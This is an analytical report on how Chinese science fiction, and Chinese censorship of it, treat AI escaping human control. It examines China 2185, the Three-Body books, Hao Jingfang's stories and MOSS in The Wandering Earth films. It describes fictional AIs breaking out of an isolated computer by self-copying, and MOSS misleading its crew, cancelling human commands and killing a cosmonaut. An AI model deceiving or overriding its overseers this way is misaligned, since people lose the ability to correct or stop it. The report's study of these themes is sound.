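# Chinese science fiction and stories of AI escaping human control

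## The question, and how fiction is vetted in China

*The Wandering Earth*, a Chinese science fiction film directed by Frant Gwo (Guo Fan in Chinese), opened at the Lunar New Year in February 2019. Its main producer was China Film Group, a state-owned company. In the story, humanity fits the Earth with giant engines and steers it away from a dying Sun. When the planet looks doomed, MOSS, the computer that runs the accompanying space station, decides to abandon Earth and everyone on it and keep the station going as an ark. *'Wandering Earth 3' script keeps being revised amid China's rapid tech progress* (Jiang, 2026) reports that the film earned 4.687 billion yuan (about $694 million) at the box office. It is still among the ten highest-grossing films ever shown in China. A prequel featuring the same computer earned 4.043 billion yuan in 2023.

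Chinese cinemas may show only films licensed by the film authority, which belongs to the Communist Party's propaganda department. Officials there therefore approved a film in which a machine abandons nearly all of humanity, and a state company had paid for much of the film. Did fiction let people in China imagine an AI catastrophe that they could not have discussed directly, or did officials approve the film for a more ordinary reason?

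*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. For example, a city might put an AI system in charge of its power grid with orders to prevent blackouts, and the system might cut off a hospital to save the rest of the network. This is a dangerous fault, but the city has not lost control if its engineers can overrule the system and restore the hospital's power. It has lost control if the system has locked them out because reconnecting the hospital might cause a blackout.

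In this report, a *rogue AI* is a fictional AI that works against its makers, whether or not it rebels. The grid system, for example, never rebels, but a story about it would still be a rogue-AI story because it carries out its order to the letter in a way that nobody who gave the order would endorse.

The films grew out of a story Liu Cixin published in 2000. Liu, a computer engineer by profession, has been writing since 1989 and is China's best-known science fiction author. His novel *The Three-Body Problem* won the Hugo Award, the genre's most famous international prize, in 2015. He has a producer's credit on both Wandering Earth films, though Gwo's team invented most of what happens in them. The near-collision with Jupiter that fills the first film takes up about five paragraphs of Liu's text. The third film is still at the script stage.

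The genre's main magazine is *Science Fiction World*, a monthly from Chengdu that dates from 1979. Its circulation peaked at 300,000 to 400,000 after 1999, when an issue happened to cover memory transplants, the essay topic in that year's university entrance exam. Circulation is now about 130,000. The magazine comes under the Sichuan Provincial Association for Science and Technology rather than a private publisher.

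### Print

In print, an editor usually decides whether a story appears. Under the State Council's *Administrative Regulation on Publishing (Revised in 2024)* (2024), only licensed publishers may bring out books and magazines. An applicant for a licence needs a sponsoring organisation and a supervising body that the national regulator recognises, then approval from the province and then from Beijing. Book publishers submit their annual plans to the provincial authorities. Any book or magazine content on a "major topic" that touches national security or social stability needs separate clearance and filing in advance.

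The regulation also has a list of banned content, which includes state secrets, superstition, obscenity and material that would "undermine social stability", but not AI.

Private companies also commission books, but they cannot issue the book number that every title needs, so they buy one from a state publisher. The regulation forbids this trade, but it continues. Cheung (2025), in *Dancing in Chains*, reported prices of up to 60,000 yuan (about $8,250) per number, compared with 10,000 to 20,000 yuan in the early 2010s. The state publisher is responsible for the book even though it did not commission it, so it checks the manuscript for content that could get it into trouble. Cheung describes these publishers as "frontline censors".

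Officials can still intervene, though they rarely do. The Taipei Times (2013) described a regulator that could order chapters removed or cancel a whole book, in addition to the in-house censors that China's 560 publishing houses had to employ. Publishers do nearly all the censoring of books themselves, before publication, to avoid reprisals afterward, according to PEN American Center's *Censorship and Conscience* (2015).

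### Film

Film is vetted differently because the state reviews the work directly, twice. The governing statute is the Film Industry Promotion Law (*中华人民共和国电影产业促进法*), which the National People's Congress Standing Committee passed in 2016 and which has been in force since March 2017.

A company that wants to make a film first files an outline of the script with the national or provincial film authority. The outline is enough for most subjects, but the authority requires the full script if the film involves a "major theme" or deals with national security, diplomacy, ethnic affairs, religion or the military. AI is again not on the list, though a film with many soldiers and a world government could easily require a full script on other grounds. If the outline or script passes, the authority announces the project and issues a certificate, and shooting can begin.

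The finished film then goes back for review. At least five experts assess it, and the authority has thirty days to decide. If it approves the film, it issues the film licence, whose golden dragon emblem appears at the start of the film. If it refuses, it must give the applicant written reasons. Any later change to the content requires another review. A film without the licence cannot be shown in cinemas, on streaming sites or at festivals, or released on disc. A distributor who shows an unlicensed film can face a fine of ten to twenty times the takings, followed by a five-year ban from the business.

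Although vetting is quick on paper, producers submit and resubmit scripts, synopses and footage over a long period, according to The World of Chinese's *Dealing with China's Cinema Censorship* (2021). An earlier account, MCLC's *Behind the scenes of film censorship*, describes about fifty censors, most of them over fifty years old. Five of them watched each new film, scored it from 1 to 5 and suggested changes.

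China's film regulator changed while *The Wandering Earth* was in production. The project cleared script filing in July 2016, under the older rules, and Gwo shot it between May and September 2017. In April 2018 a reform moved film regulation from a government agency to the direct control of the Party's Central Propaganda Department, according to Lingua Sinica's *China Film Administration*. The film was released in February 2019, so the new regulator most likely licensed it. The prequel, which began production in 2021, went through the new system from start to finish.

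The novelist Yu Hua thinks censors treat film more harshly than print because of economic incentives. In a passage reproduced in Facts and Details' *Yu Hua on Censorship in China*, he points out that publishers have to make money, so a daring editor will take a chance on a risky book that might sell, while a film censor could reject everything and draw the same salary. If Yu is right, a film about a rogue AI was harder to get past censors than a magazine story about one.

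### Online

Most Chinese fiction readers are probably online. The South China Morning Post reported 455 million readers and 17.6 million authors of web literature for 2019. That is too much writing for state editors to read, so the authorities make the platforms responsible for vetting it. In a 2020 notice, the authorities told platforms to assess content more strictly and to register authors under their real names, China Daily reported. The regulator had earlier announced it would score sites out of 100 on how well they upheld socialist values and scrutinize those below 60 more closely, according to Sixth Tone's *China Says Online Literature Must Uphold Socialist Values*.

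An author's work must first pass a filter for sensitive words. Yao Jingjing, a full-time web novelist, told the South China Morning Post that even the word for "ghost" had stopped getting through. Writers used to break up such words with hyphens or spell them in Latin letters. Once platforms rejected those forms too, writers substituted a wrong character with the same sound and apologised to readers in a note at the front. Such a filter catches words far better than plots, so a novel about a computer that takes over a city might get through a filter that immediately flags a ghost story.

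Separate rules govern comments, including danmaku, the viewer remarks that scroll across a video while it plays. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Administrative Provisions on Comment Threading Services on the Internet (Revised in 2022)* (2022) requires sites to verify each commenter's identity, though people may post under an alias. Sites must check comments on news before they appear. They must inspect other comments, which would include a fan's joke about MOSS, in real time and remove whatever is illegal or "negative". The fan comments still online are therefore those that moderators did not remove.

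### Where self-censorship comes in

An author, editor or studio that fears a refusal may self-censor, removing material before any of these steps. Vague rules encourage this. Peter Goff, who co-founded a chain of bookshops in China, told Cheung that the whole system rests on "strategic ambiguity", in which nobody defines what is acceptable and the penalties for guessing wrong can be serious, so everyone errs on the side of caution.

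The guesses can differ greatly from the written rules. Zhang Shizhi, a former executive at a state publisher in Sichuan, told Cheung that a superior had turned down a memoir of a childhood in the north-eastern rust belt because its tone was gloomy, although the publishing regulation doesn't forbid gloom. A novel in which machines wipe out humanity is gloomy too, so an editor could hesitate over it even without a rule about AI.

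Studios, which have more money at stake, behave the same way. Period dramas fell from 14 percent of television studios' applications for filming permission in 2018 to 9 percent in 2020. The World of Chinese attributes the drop to studios avoiding trouble.

### Why a censor's silence is hard to read

If a researcher finds no rogue-AI films that the authorities refused, officials may have had no objection to the theme, or studios may have expected an objection and never filed the scripts. It is hard to tell which from outside. Refusals are also harder to find than approvals, because the film law requires the authority to publish its approvals but only to notify the applicant of a refusal, so the public record consists mostly of approvals.

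Censors may also raise no objection to a story because they never looked at it. Zhu Ying, a film scholar at Hong Kong Baptist University quoted in The World of Chinese, said that censors tend to ignore frivolous entertainment until it becomes too popular. That could well explain how a robot story got into a magazine, but it can't explain *The Wandering Earth*, which officials reviewed at two stages and which then drew an enormous audience, with a sequel four years later. The lack of any objection to that film shows that by 2019 a rogue AI was acceptable in a big patriotic film.

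Reviewers license a whole film, so a licence doesn't show why they allowed the theme of AI escaping human control. They may have thought hard about MOSS or barely noticed it. It is safest to call cinema a *tolerated channel* for the theme, meaning that the authorities let it pass there without necessarily approving of it.

### Three readings

There are at least three possible explanations for that tolerance. Each predicts that *The Wandering Earth* would get a licence, so choosing between them requires evidence other than the film's success.

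On the **shelter reading**, people could say things about AI in fiction that they could not say in plain speech. This is the most interesting explanation and the one that needs the most proof. There would have to be evidence that somebody restricted plain speech on the same theme in the same period, such as a deleted essay about AI escaping human control or an instruction to newspapers to avoid the subject. Evidence that China censors a great deal is not enough, because the restriction has to concern this subject. A writer's admission that a story was used as cover would also help. If Chinese scientists and journalists were free to warn about loss of control under their own names, they did not need fiction to do it.

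The **indifference reading** is that rogue AI was not politically sensitive in any form, so fiction needed no special permission. Open discussion of the danger outside fiction would support this reading. So would a pattern of censors objecting only to other things in films about AI, such as sex or ghosts. One documented order to cut a machine's revolt because of the revolt itself would seriously weaken the reading.

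A 2013 remark by the novelist Han Song could support either the indifference reading or the shelter reading. Ooi's *Chinese Science Fiction* quotes him as saying that people in China see the genre as "inconsequential" because it can't solve real problems, though the government can step in if a work goes too far. Han was talking about official indifference to the whole genre, while the indifference reading needs indifference to a particular theme. If officials ignored science fiction because they thought it trivial, it would also be a rather good place to hide something, as the shelter reading suggests.

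On the **sponsorship reading**, the state promoted science fiction for its own purposes and the rogue-AI theme came along with it. The promotion is easy to document. Ooi mentions a State Council plan of 2016 to spread scientific literacy, partly through science fiction. Ferrario, in *Beijing's new passion for science fiction*, describes China Film Group as working under direct Party supervision with a mandate beyond profit, in a genre that the Party had condemned as "spiritual pollution" until the late 1980s. (Ferrario also calls *The Wandering Earth* the first Chinese science fiction film, which is wrong by almost forty years.)

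Molly Silk of the University of Manchester makes the most detailed case, in a 2020 paper on the first film. Silk argues that its united world government, UN-style emblem and self-sacrificing Chinese astronaut match the official picture of China's space programme as peaceful and good for everyone. The match is convincing. Silk infers from it that officials shaped the script, but the paper cites no instruction to the filmmakers. Silk's argument is also about space and doesn't involve the computer, which is roughly what the sponsorship reading would predict. That reading would be stronger if official praise for the films focused on rockets and national pride and left out MOSS, and weaker if rogue-AI stories did just as well without any state backing.

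More than one of these can be true, and the answer may depend on the year and the medium. For example, a magazine story in the 1990s had to satisfy an editor in Chengdu, while the 2023 film had to satisfy the Central Propaganda Department.

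## Runaway machines in the stories of Liu Cixin and other writers

The film team invented MOSS, the computer in *The Wandering Earth*, which does not appear in Liu's novella of the same name. The novella was first published in *Science Fiction World* in July 2000, according to Margins' catalogue page for the book, *The Wandering Earth*. Its narrator grows up as the engines push the Earth out of the solar system. The trouble comes from other people, and no computer decides anything of importance. Many people stop believing that the Sun is about to flare up, so they overthrow the Unity Government and put its last defenders to death. The Sun then flares up.

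Before 2019, readers in China therefore had to look elsewhere for stories about an AI escaping human control. Liu himself had written something like one in 1989, and by 2017 at least two other well-known authors had imagined whole societies managed by an AI. If editors had been allowing the theme for two decades, the film broke no taboo. But machines in Chinese science fiction often represent something else, such as the state or the economy, so each plot needs to be checked against what AI researchers mean by loss of control.

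Stories about AI escaping human control usually imagine it happening in one of a few ways. A system may follow its goal too literally, as an AI in charge of a power grid might. Such a system has a reason to avoid being switched off, copy itself and gather resources, because doing so makes nearly any goal easier to reach. Or people may hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back, even though no system rebels. An enemy using an obedient AI as a weapon is a different danger, since somebody still controls it.

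### Copies of the dead

Liu's first novel, *China 2185*, is the oldest of these works and comes closest to what the researchers describe. It has never come out as a book. Song (2015), in *After 1989*, dates the start of the writing to February 1989, while the introduction to *A translation of the prologue from "China 2185" by Liu Cixin* (2019) dates the start to 1985 and the completion to two months before the army crushed the Tiananmen protests. A state publisher was unlikely to accept a novel that brings Mao Zedong back to life, and readers have only found it online.

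The story opens on Tiananmen Square, on a June night in 2185. A young engineer goes to Mao's mausoleum, wins over the old watchman with a bottle of expensive liquor and scans Mao's brain. His scanner records the molecular structure, and software at his research institute then simulates how the molecules would behave. The institute tried this on a bottle of milk, and the simulated milk went sour after three days. The engineer has already scanned five other dead brains. When the watchman asks what will happen if a computer runs one of them, he says he doesn't know and wants to find out.

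All six copies of human minds wake up. Nobody designed or trained them, so they are very different from a chatbot. *Translator's Foreword*, the introduction to an amateur English version, nevertheless attributes the copies to an advance in artificial intelligence, and the characters in the novel treat them as software they do not understand.

*A translation of chapter 8 from "China 2185" by Liu Cixin* (2019) is about the argument over what to do with this software, which anyone who follows AI safety will find oddly familiar. The government keeps the six on a single computer disconnected from the national network. China's parliament now consists of the whole population, two billion people who debate and vote from their terminals while a supercomputer summarises their opinions for the country's leader. A quarter of them call the isolation illegal house arrest, because the Supreme People's Court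 has recognised the six as citizens. Seventy-three percent disagree, arguing that the network runs the country's industry, transport and defence, that research on this kind of software has barely begun, and that "human technology is unable to control it".

The cautious side is winning easily until people notice that the six are missing from the Congress and ask why. The leader admits that she has no legal basis for excluding them. The public now argues much more about whether the government may break the constitution than about whether the software is safe, and 51.4 percent vote to let the six take part. A lieutenant connects the computer and types a polite request that the six go no further into the network, and one of the old men promises that they won't. The disaster starts moments after the Congress moves on to other business and 93 percent of citizens agree that a digital mind should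 not lead the country, because it could easily expand its power and would be hard to control.

One of the six, an ordinary old man, copies himself millions of times. The copies establish a state inside the network, the Republic of Huaxia (an ancient name for China), which takes over the wired systems and brings the country close to nuclear war with the Soviet Union. The government ends the republic by shutting down the entire network. According to Song, the republic lasts 850 years in its own time and two hours in everyone else's. An encyclopedia article, *China 2185*, adds that before the shutdown takes effect, the copies work on a digital model of Chinese culture, which they expect to last as long as the Sun. (One minute outside the network is about seven years for them.) The leader then decides to build a new network that, unlike the old one, will not be open to everyone.

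Much of this matches the research on loss of control. Researchers use the term "boxing" for keeping a system off the network until people understand it, and they have long worried that somebody will open the box for reasons that seem good at the time. Liu had recognized this risk by 1989. He also saw that copying makes it useless to deal with one machine at a time, and that a fast enough system leaves its opponents almost no time to act. The humans recover control, but only by switching off what their society runs on.

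The motive fits less well. The old man wants a country of his own, as plenty of people have before him, and is not pursuing a badly worded goal that someone gave him. Critics have mostly read the novel as political, and Song calls it China's first political cyberpunk novel. *Long Live Chairman Mao*, an essay on Mao's afterlife as a relic, describes the copies as a Maoist army dismayed that China has turned away from revolution. In Song's reading, Mao's own copy does not cause the uprising, and it ends the book by telling the leader that any attempt at immortality is futile. *Imagining Modernity in the 1980s*, a Chinese paper on the novel, treats the war between the two republics as an ideological clash between modern nationalism and an older loyalty to culture.

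These readings disagree, but they are right about the main subject. In the spring of 1989, a scene in which the Chinese public overrules its leader by less than three percentage points, with terrible results, was about more than software. Liu was writing mainly about something else, but he got the mechanism of an AI disaster largely right.

### A prank with too many authors

Liu returned to runaway software in 2010 with a comic story. One of its Chinese titles means "The Taiyuan Curse", after the capital of Shanxi province, and English readers know it as "Curse 5.0". In December 2009 a heartbroken programmer writes a virus that displays insults about her ex-boyfriend on every computer it infects. Ten years later, internet archaeologists find it and release version 2.0. Other people make each later version more advanced, and the result, according to the blurb in Margins' *Curse 5.0*, is a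 "bizarre sort of end of days". Liu himself is a character in the story, and by the time of version 2.0 he is homeless and fighting a fantasy novelist over discarded instant noodles.

Of all these works, this one comes closest to showing literal obedience. The virus has no goals of its own and runs whatever code the last person left in it. It becomes a problem because that code can do more and more. No single contributor is responsible for the whole, and the woman who started it cannot call it back. AI policy researchers have a similar worry about models that anyone can download and modify, because each change may look small and the original developer cannot undo it.

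The virus isn't much of an AI, though, and the story is hard to take as a warning. Strange Horizons, reviewing the English collection that includes it, found that ridiculousness could obscure the ethical questions, which seems fair here. The ridiculousness may also have helped the story get published, since comic details like the instant noodles could have distracted an editor looking for a threat to social stability.

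### A weapon that obeys

Most Chinese readers who came across a dangerous AI in print before 2019 probably did so in Liu's Three-Body trilogy. *Science Fiction World* serialised the first part in 2006, and the books came out between 2008 and 2010. The last volume made the bestseller lists of China's major newspapers, according to Song, and was discussed on television.

In the first volume, Ye Wenjie, who lost her faith in humanity when Red Guards persecuted her father, picks up a signal from a hostile alien civilisation, the Trisolarans, and invites them to invade. Their fleet will take about four centuries to arrive. The Trisolarans fear that human science will overtake theirs in the meantime, so they send ahead *sophons*, supercomputers each built into a single proton. Sophons spoil the results of particle accelerators, which halts basic physics, and they can eavesdrop on any conversation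 on Earth. At the end of the volume, humanity knows all this but cannot stop it.

The sophons are a frightening use of AI, but they do exactly what their makers want, so they are not rogue AIs in the sense used here. Humans never controlled them, and the danger is misuse by an enemy. If readers took a lesson about AI from the trilogy, it was that a rival with better computers can hold you back forever. That lesson is about competition between powers, and it is compatible with official enthusiasm for the technology.

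The novelist Chen Qiufan has compared consumer capitalism since the Cold War to the sophons, because he thinks it stops people from imagining a utopian future, just as the sophons stop progress in physics.

### Letting the machine run things

In Han Song's 2000 novel *Red Star Over America*, an AI comes to plan every Chinese citizen's life in advance without attacking anyone or escaping. By 2066 the United States has collapsed into a second civil war and China is the leading power. *Sociotechnical Imaginaries in Contemporary Chinese Science Fiction* (Nummi, 2022) attributes China's rise to its "succumbing" to this AI, called Amando, which also looks after everyone's happiness as best it can. Amando has become conscious, and its central server has merged with the internet. People spend most of their lives in the resulting virtual world. Crime and dissent have disappeared, so China no longer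 needs a police state.

Then aliens land and declare China their promised land, or *fudi*, a Chinese word that is also a euphemism for a cemetery. Amando provides no help. The narrator looks back from 2126, when no civilisation is left on Earth.

People in the novel lose control through dependence alone. They stop running their own affairs because Amando runs them better, and when a problem comes that it can't handle, they can't either. Nobody seems to have given Amando an order that it twisted, and it doesn't seize power or resist being switched off. AI researchers also describe this gradual loss of control, and many find it more plausible than a rebellion. Han wrote about it early, but his target is at least partly the dream of a perfectly managed country. Imagining a society that needs no police because nobody dissents is pointed in a one-party state. Song argued more generally, in a 2016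 essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, that Han's fiction represents a reality that mainstream literature leaves invisible and gives the genre a political meaning.

Hao Jingfang wrote her fiction with real AI in mind. She won a Hugo Award in 2016 for *Folding Beijing*, a novelette about a city whose poor have lost their work to machines. From 2017 her employer, the China Development Research Foundation, a think tank, ran a project on how AI would affect employment. Her collection *Humanity's Other Shore* (*Renzhi bi'an*), containing six stories and two essays, came out that year. Huang (2024), in *Nonhuman Sentience and the SF Other*, compares it at length with the robot stories of the American writer Isaac Asimov. Asimov's robots become more human as they become more intelligent, while Hao's AIs become stranger. Her AIs come into conflict with humans because they think differently,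 and they have no hatred of people or taste for violence. This is much closer to how researchers describe the problem than stories about vengeful robots are.

"Humanity's Island" is the clearest case. Kai Ke, a spaceship captain, returns to Earth after more than a century in frozen sleep and finds a global network called Zeus in charge. Everyone has a brain chip that connects them to Zeus, sharpens their intelligence and dulls their emotions. Society is orderly, and people do as Zeus instructs. Kai Ke objects that they have lost their free will. Zeus replies that they never had any, because a decision is only one of several possible outcomes, and often the most likely one. It wants a world that is balanced, efficient and fully controllable. Kai Ke eventually takes part of humanity to an island beyond Zeus's reach.

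Zeus optimises for things it can measure at the expense of things people care about. It also governs through implants that make citizens clever but compliant, which removes the people who might object. Both are standard fears in AI research. Some people escape at the end, but Kai Ke doesn't correct Zeus or switch it off, so the loss of control looks more permanent here than in any of the other plots.

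In "The Problem of Love", Hao explores the same fault within one household. Chen Da, a robot butler, tracks the unhappy Lin family's moods through their biological data. He is in contact with a community of far more powerful AIs, known as the gods, who live in a space made entirely of data and regard humans as statistics. The daughter considers Chen Da her most reliable companion until one night she sees him open his chest, where a heart should be, and take out the batteries. He tells her that emotions are primitive reflexes. Hao explains in her preface that she was asking whether an AI can understand inner feelings through an external indicator. Researchers ask nearly the same question about any system they train on a measurable stand-in for what they actually want.

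The other stories that Huang discusses have less to do with control. In "Where Are You" a man's company sells a program that imitates its owner, and during a quarrel it comforts his girlfriend in his voice before he can speak. Neither she nor the customers are impressed, so the program is a bad product rather than a loss of control. In "Immortality Hospital" a clinic secretly replaces dying patients with clones whose brains develop under the guidance of a chip. The son who exposes the scheme turns out to be a clone himself. The hospital's founder is responsible for the deception, and the chips work as he intended.

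The essays are better evidence than the stories of what fiction allowed people to say. In them, Hao asked under her own name and in plain prose whether AI will destroy humanity and how much human work it will take over. One is titled "How Long until Super Artificial Intelligence Appears". Her answer was fairly mild. She worried less about extinction than about people who reduce themselves to their data and come to resemble machines. Still, the publication of these essays in the same book as the stories counts against the shelter reading. A single book can't settle the matter, because a publisher may accept from a prize-winning novelist what a newspaper would not print.

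### Companions, bricks and ants

Many Chinese robot stories from these years contain no danger. Nummi's thesis is mainly about two of them, both available in English in Ken Liu's translations. Xia Jia's "Goodnight, Melancholy" is about machines that respond to human feelings and keep people company. The hero of Fei Dao's "The Robot Who Liked to Tell Tall Tales" is a comic liar, and Nummi connects the story with the difficulty of explaining what an AI is doing. Such an AI could easily become a threat, but Fei Dao made it a storyteller. Xia and Fei Dao belong to a younger generation than Liu and Han. Their work is a reason to doubt any claim that Chinese science fiction was preparing its readers for an AI catastrophe, since a reader of the genre might have come away thinking of robots mainly as companions.

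Other stories have the catastrophe but hardly any machine. In Wang Jinkang's novel *Ant Life* (Fujian People's Publishing House, 2007), a young man sent to the countryside during the Cultural Revolution extracts a substance from ants that makes people selfless and sprays the whole village with it. For a while everyone works happily for the common good, but an ant colony needs a ruler, so he has to become one, and the villagers begin killing people from other groups like their own. An AI researcher could use the plot to teach how a benevolent designer's simple version of goodness can go wrong in a way he did not foresee. But Wang's subject is Mao's China, and one character draws a conclusion about rulers: "There is no reliable mechanism that can consistently keep producing gods" who stay selfless.

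In Han Song's "Regenerated Bricks", which the magazine *Wenyi fengshang* published in December 2010, the AI is a building material. After an earthquake modelled on the one that killed nearly 70,000 people in Sichuan in 2008, architects make intelligent bricks from the rubble and the human remains in it. The bricks are a great commercial success, and builders ship them to other planets. Wherever the bricks go, people hear the dead whispering and weeping. Nobody loses control of the bricks, and Han's subject is the death and suffering behind China's growth.

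This sort of reading can go too far. Macmillan's *Introduction* to the 2016 anthology *Invisible Planets* warns that readers do the stories a disservice if they look only for geopolitics, and Hao's Zeus does seem to be about AI. But Liu, Han and Wang repeatedly use the machine or the experiment to write about who governs China and what people lose as a result. This is nearly the opposite of the shelter reading, which holds that AI was the delicate subject and fiction gave writers cover to discuss it. In *China 2185* and *Red Star Over America*, the AI is, if anything, a cover for writing about political power, which is the delicate subject.

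The printed version of *The Three-Body Problem* supports the same conclusion. The online version opens with Red Guards publicly humiliating an astrophysicist and names Mao as the leader who orders the search for alien life. The printed version keeps the sophons, but Song notes that it moves the Red Guard scene later and removes Mao's name.

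## MOSS in the Wandering Earth films

MOSS is simpler than most of the machines in the printed stories, and it doesn't obviously represent Mao or the market economy. It carries out a plan that the people aboard its space station would never have agreed to. Whether this makes it a rebel depends on who gave it the plan, and the answer changes between the first film and the prequel.

### The first film

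Most of the first film takes place in 2075. The Earth is leaving the solar system and passes close to Jupiter to pick up speed. MOSS runs the Navigator station, which flies about 100,000 kilometres from Earth and handles the planet's warnings, navigation and communications. Liu Peiqiang, a Chinese astronaut, has spent seventeen years on board and is about to go home to his son.

Then Jupiter's gravity surges. Earthquakes stop 4,771 of the Earth's 10,000 engines, and the two planets will collide in 37 hours. The United Earth Government orders rescue teams everywhere to restart the engines at any cost. MOSS announces that the station will switch to low power so that all its resources can go to the rescue, and it puts the crew into hibernation. Moegirlpedia's *Template:电影流浪地球TOP*, a page in a Chinese fan encyclopedia, transcribes these announcements and reproduces a history of the fictional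 world from the film's official production notes.

Liu gets out of hibernation and discovers that the station is leaving. MOSS has given up on the Earth and plans to use the station as an ark. It wakes a Russian cosmonaut, Makarov, to stop Liu, but Makarov takes Liu's side. They move along the outside of the station until its automatic defences kill Makarov. Liu reaches the control room and tries to override the evacuation, but MOSS cancels his commands. Other astronauts object too, and TV Tropes, a fan-written catalogue of plot devices, points out shots of them trying to get out of hibernation.

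On the ground, the rescuers restart all the steering engines and 71 percent of the ones that push the planet forward, but it isn't enough. Although MOSS is abandoning the people of Earth, it broadcasts a tender farewell to the whole planet. It praises the 1.5 million rescuers and advises everyone to go home, hug their parents and spend the last seven days with their families.

Liu's son, Liu Qi, suggests another way to save the Earth. Jupiter is pulling away the Earth's air, and exploding the mixture of oxygen and hydrogen between the planets might push the Earth clear. The rescuers modify an engine to shoot a huge flame, but it doesn't ignite the gas. Liu Peiqiang then switches off the fire extinguishers in the control room and, according to TV Tropes, sets MOSS alight with a bottle of vodka. He flies the station into the flame, and the explosion kills him but saves the Earth.

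### Whose plan it was

MOSS defends itself in its announcements. It had worked out how the rescue would end 0.42 seconds after the emergency plan began. The government knew the forecast and went ahead anyway, and MOSS calls the effort doomed from the start. It is leaving, it explains, so that human civilisation can continue. Chinese military commentary later took up the question of whether this was desertion, in a piece titled *In “The Wandering Earth” Do We Encounter a Defection by MOSS?*

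The production notes make MOSS much easier to defend. In them, scientists spend the early 2030s arguing about whether to move the planet or build ships, and the ship faction loses. Its leader, a Brazilian named Gilmar Dos Santos, carries on in secret with a small group that works on long-distance spacecraft and AI. In 2041 the group sends a confidential proposal to the United Nations. (The notes say United Nations where the films have the United Earth Government.) The group wants to build a large station, supposedly for navigation, and stock it with everything needed to start again elsewhere. This backup is called the Kindling plan (*Huozhong* in Chinese). Gilmar adds that an AI should have actual control of the station, to make sure the plan is carried out. The United Nations approves the plan in secret in 2043 and tells the public only about the navigation station. A year later MOSS is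 ready, and it helps to design the station it will run.

MOSS has to preserve the station's cargo of 300,000 fertilised human eggs, 100 million crop seeds, the genetic maps of all known plants and animals, and a digital library of human civilisation. No living people are included in what it must preserve, and although the crew may come along, the plan would work without them.

It is harder to say who could overrule MOSS. The crew could not, and Gilmar evidently wanted it that way. People who have to leave their families to die will probably hesitate, and the plan fails if they do. Liu confirms the worry when he destroys the ark to save his son. A designer who wanted to protect the backup from human feelings had good reason to keep the controls away from humans.

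The government presumably could have called off the evacuation, but the plan was meant for use if the Earth was already lost, and MOSS decided when that had happened. It announced that the Wandering Earth project had failed and renamed the station's mission at the same time. The main flaw in the arrangement was that the same system ran the backup, judged whether the main plan had failed, and gained complete freedom of action once it judged that it had. An AI running a city's power grid would pose the same problem if it could declare an emergency and no longer had to obey the engineers during one.

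The government had also contradicted itself. According to the notes, ten years after approving the Kindling plan, it wrote an official creed into its charter declaring that anyone who damages the Wandering Earth project openly betrays humanity. MOSS was following orders if the project had failed by the time the station left, but was a traitor under the charter if the project could still succeed. The Earth's survival showed that it could, though nobody knew how when MOSS decided.

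### Rebel or servant

Judging by the first film alone, MOSS looks much more like a servant than a rebel. Its superiors approved its goal, it tells the government what it expects to happen, and it shows no resentment of people. Reactor's *Liu Cixin’s The Wandering Earth Is Now a Striking SF Film* finds no real villain in the story apart from the computer, and adds that its cruel acts are meant to keep humanity alive. A film guide from Ohio State University points out that the Earth can be saved only once MOSS is gone. Both are right, and the plot is interesting because MOSS stands in the way of humanity's survival while trying to ensure it.

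Some of MOSS's conduct is still hard to explain as mere obedience. It told the crew that hibernation would free up resources for the rescue, although it had already concluded that the rescue was pointless. If it believed its own forecast, it was at least misleading them. The station also killed Makarov. Nothing in the notes suggests that anyone ordered MOSS to lie to the crew or kill them. But a machine with a single overriding goal would do the same if it expected the crew to interfere, so this conduct doesn't require a rebellion either. AI researchers worry about deception and resistance to shutdown because a system can arrive at both from an ordinary instruction.

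By the definition of loss of control, the crew lose control of MOSS as soon as they are asleep. Whether the government loses control is less clear, because it had approved the ark. But near the end, Liu persuades the government to broadcast an appeal for more help at the engine, despite MOSS's doubts. From then on, the people responsible for MOSS are supporting an effort that MOSS has judged hopeless, and only one man with a bottle can stop MOSS.

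MOSS correctly calculated that the engines were too weak, but it missed that blowing up the station could provide the ignition. Because its task was to protect the station, this was the solution it was least likely to consider.

Casale offers a different explanation in a guest essay, *Sci-Fi, AI and the New Chinese Dream*. In this account MOSS is a utilitarian that runs the numbers, while Liu is illogical and "almost selfish" but has hope. The numbers don't support this very well. Suppose that Liu's crash has a probability *p* of saving the Earth, that the ark would certainly reach its destination, and that each embryo counts as one life. The Earth has 3.5 billion people and the ark 300,000 embryos. The crash then saves more lives on average whenever

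*p* × 3,500,000,000 > 300,000,

which is true if *p* is more than about 1 in 12,000. A utilitarian who counts the people alive in 2075 should therefore crash the station even on terrible odds.

MOSS was trying to make sure that civilisation continued, and for that purpose 300,000 embryos are nearly as good as 3.5 billion people. By that standard, the crash is worth trying only if it is more likely to work than the ark is to arrive. A utilitarian who cares about all future generations might agree with MOSS. Liu and MOSS could have accepted the same forecast and still disagreed, because they wanted to save different things.

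MOSS mostly reminded Western viewers of HAL 9000, the computer in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Sorg and Pearce, in *Not All Who Wander*, thought MOSS's voice resembled those of HAL and the robots in *Moon* and *WALL-E*. Gwo has said he admires Kubrick's film. Like MOSS, HAL has a red camera eye and knows the secret purpose of a mission, and its victims include astronauts in hibernation. But HAL first reports a fault that doesn't exist, and its crew reasonably conclude that it has broken down. Nobody in the 2019 film finds a malfunction in MOSS, which is following its orders.

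### The prequel

*The Wandering Earth 2* (2023) starts in 2044, when builders are still working on the engines and many people would prefer another solution. The Digital Life Project, which the United Earth Government has shut down, offered to copy human minds into computers, where they could live forever without a planet. The project's supporters attack the space elevator in Gabon and destroy the station above it. Many countries then abandon the engines, but China keeps building.

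Tu Hengyu, a computer engineer, wants to use the banned technology to give his dead young daughter, Yaya, a complete life. He has kept two minutes of her recorded consciousness, but he needs a more powerful computer. In 2058 he finds one in 550W, the newest quantum computer in the 550 series. He locks himself in with it and uploads her. The engines on the Moon then explode, and the Moon begins to fall toward the Earth. Every nuclear power gives up its warheads to blow the Moon apart, and 300 older astronauts volunteer to set them off by hand. Tu drowns while trying to restart the internet, which the Earth's engines need in order to fire together. Before he dies he uploads himself, and his copy and Yaya's finish restarting the internet from inside the network.

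The digital copies of dead people recall those in *China 2185*, though this time they save everyone. In the first film, the ark carries embryos and a library, and the people alive in 2075 would be lost. Once a computer can hold a person, MOSS can also claim to preserve humanity by keeping copies of people while getting rid of the living ones.

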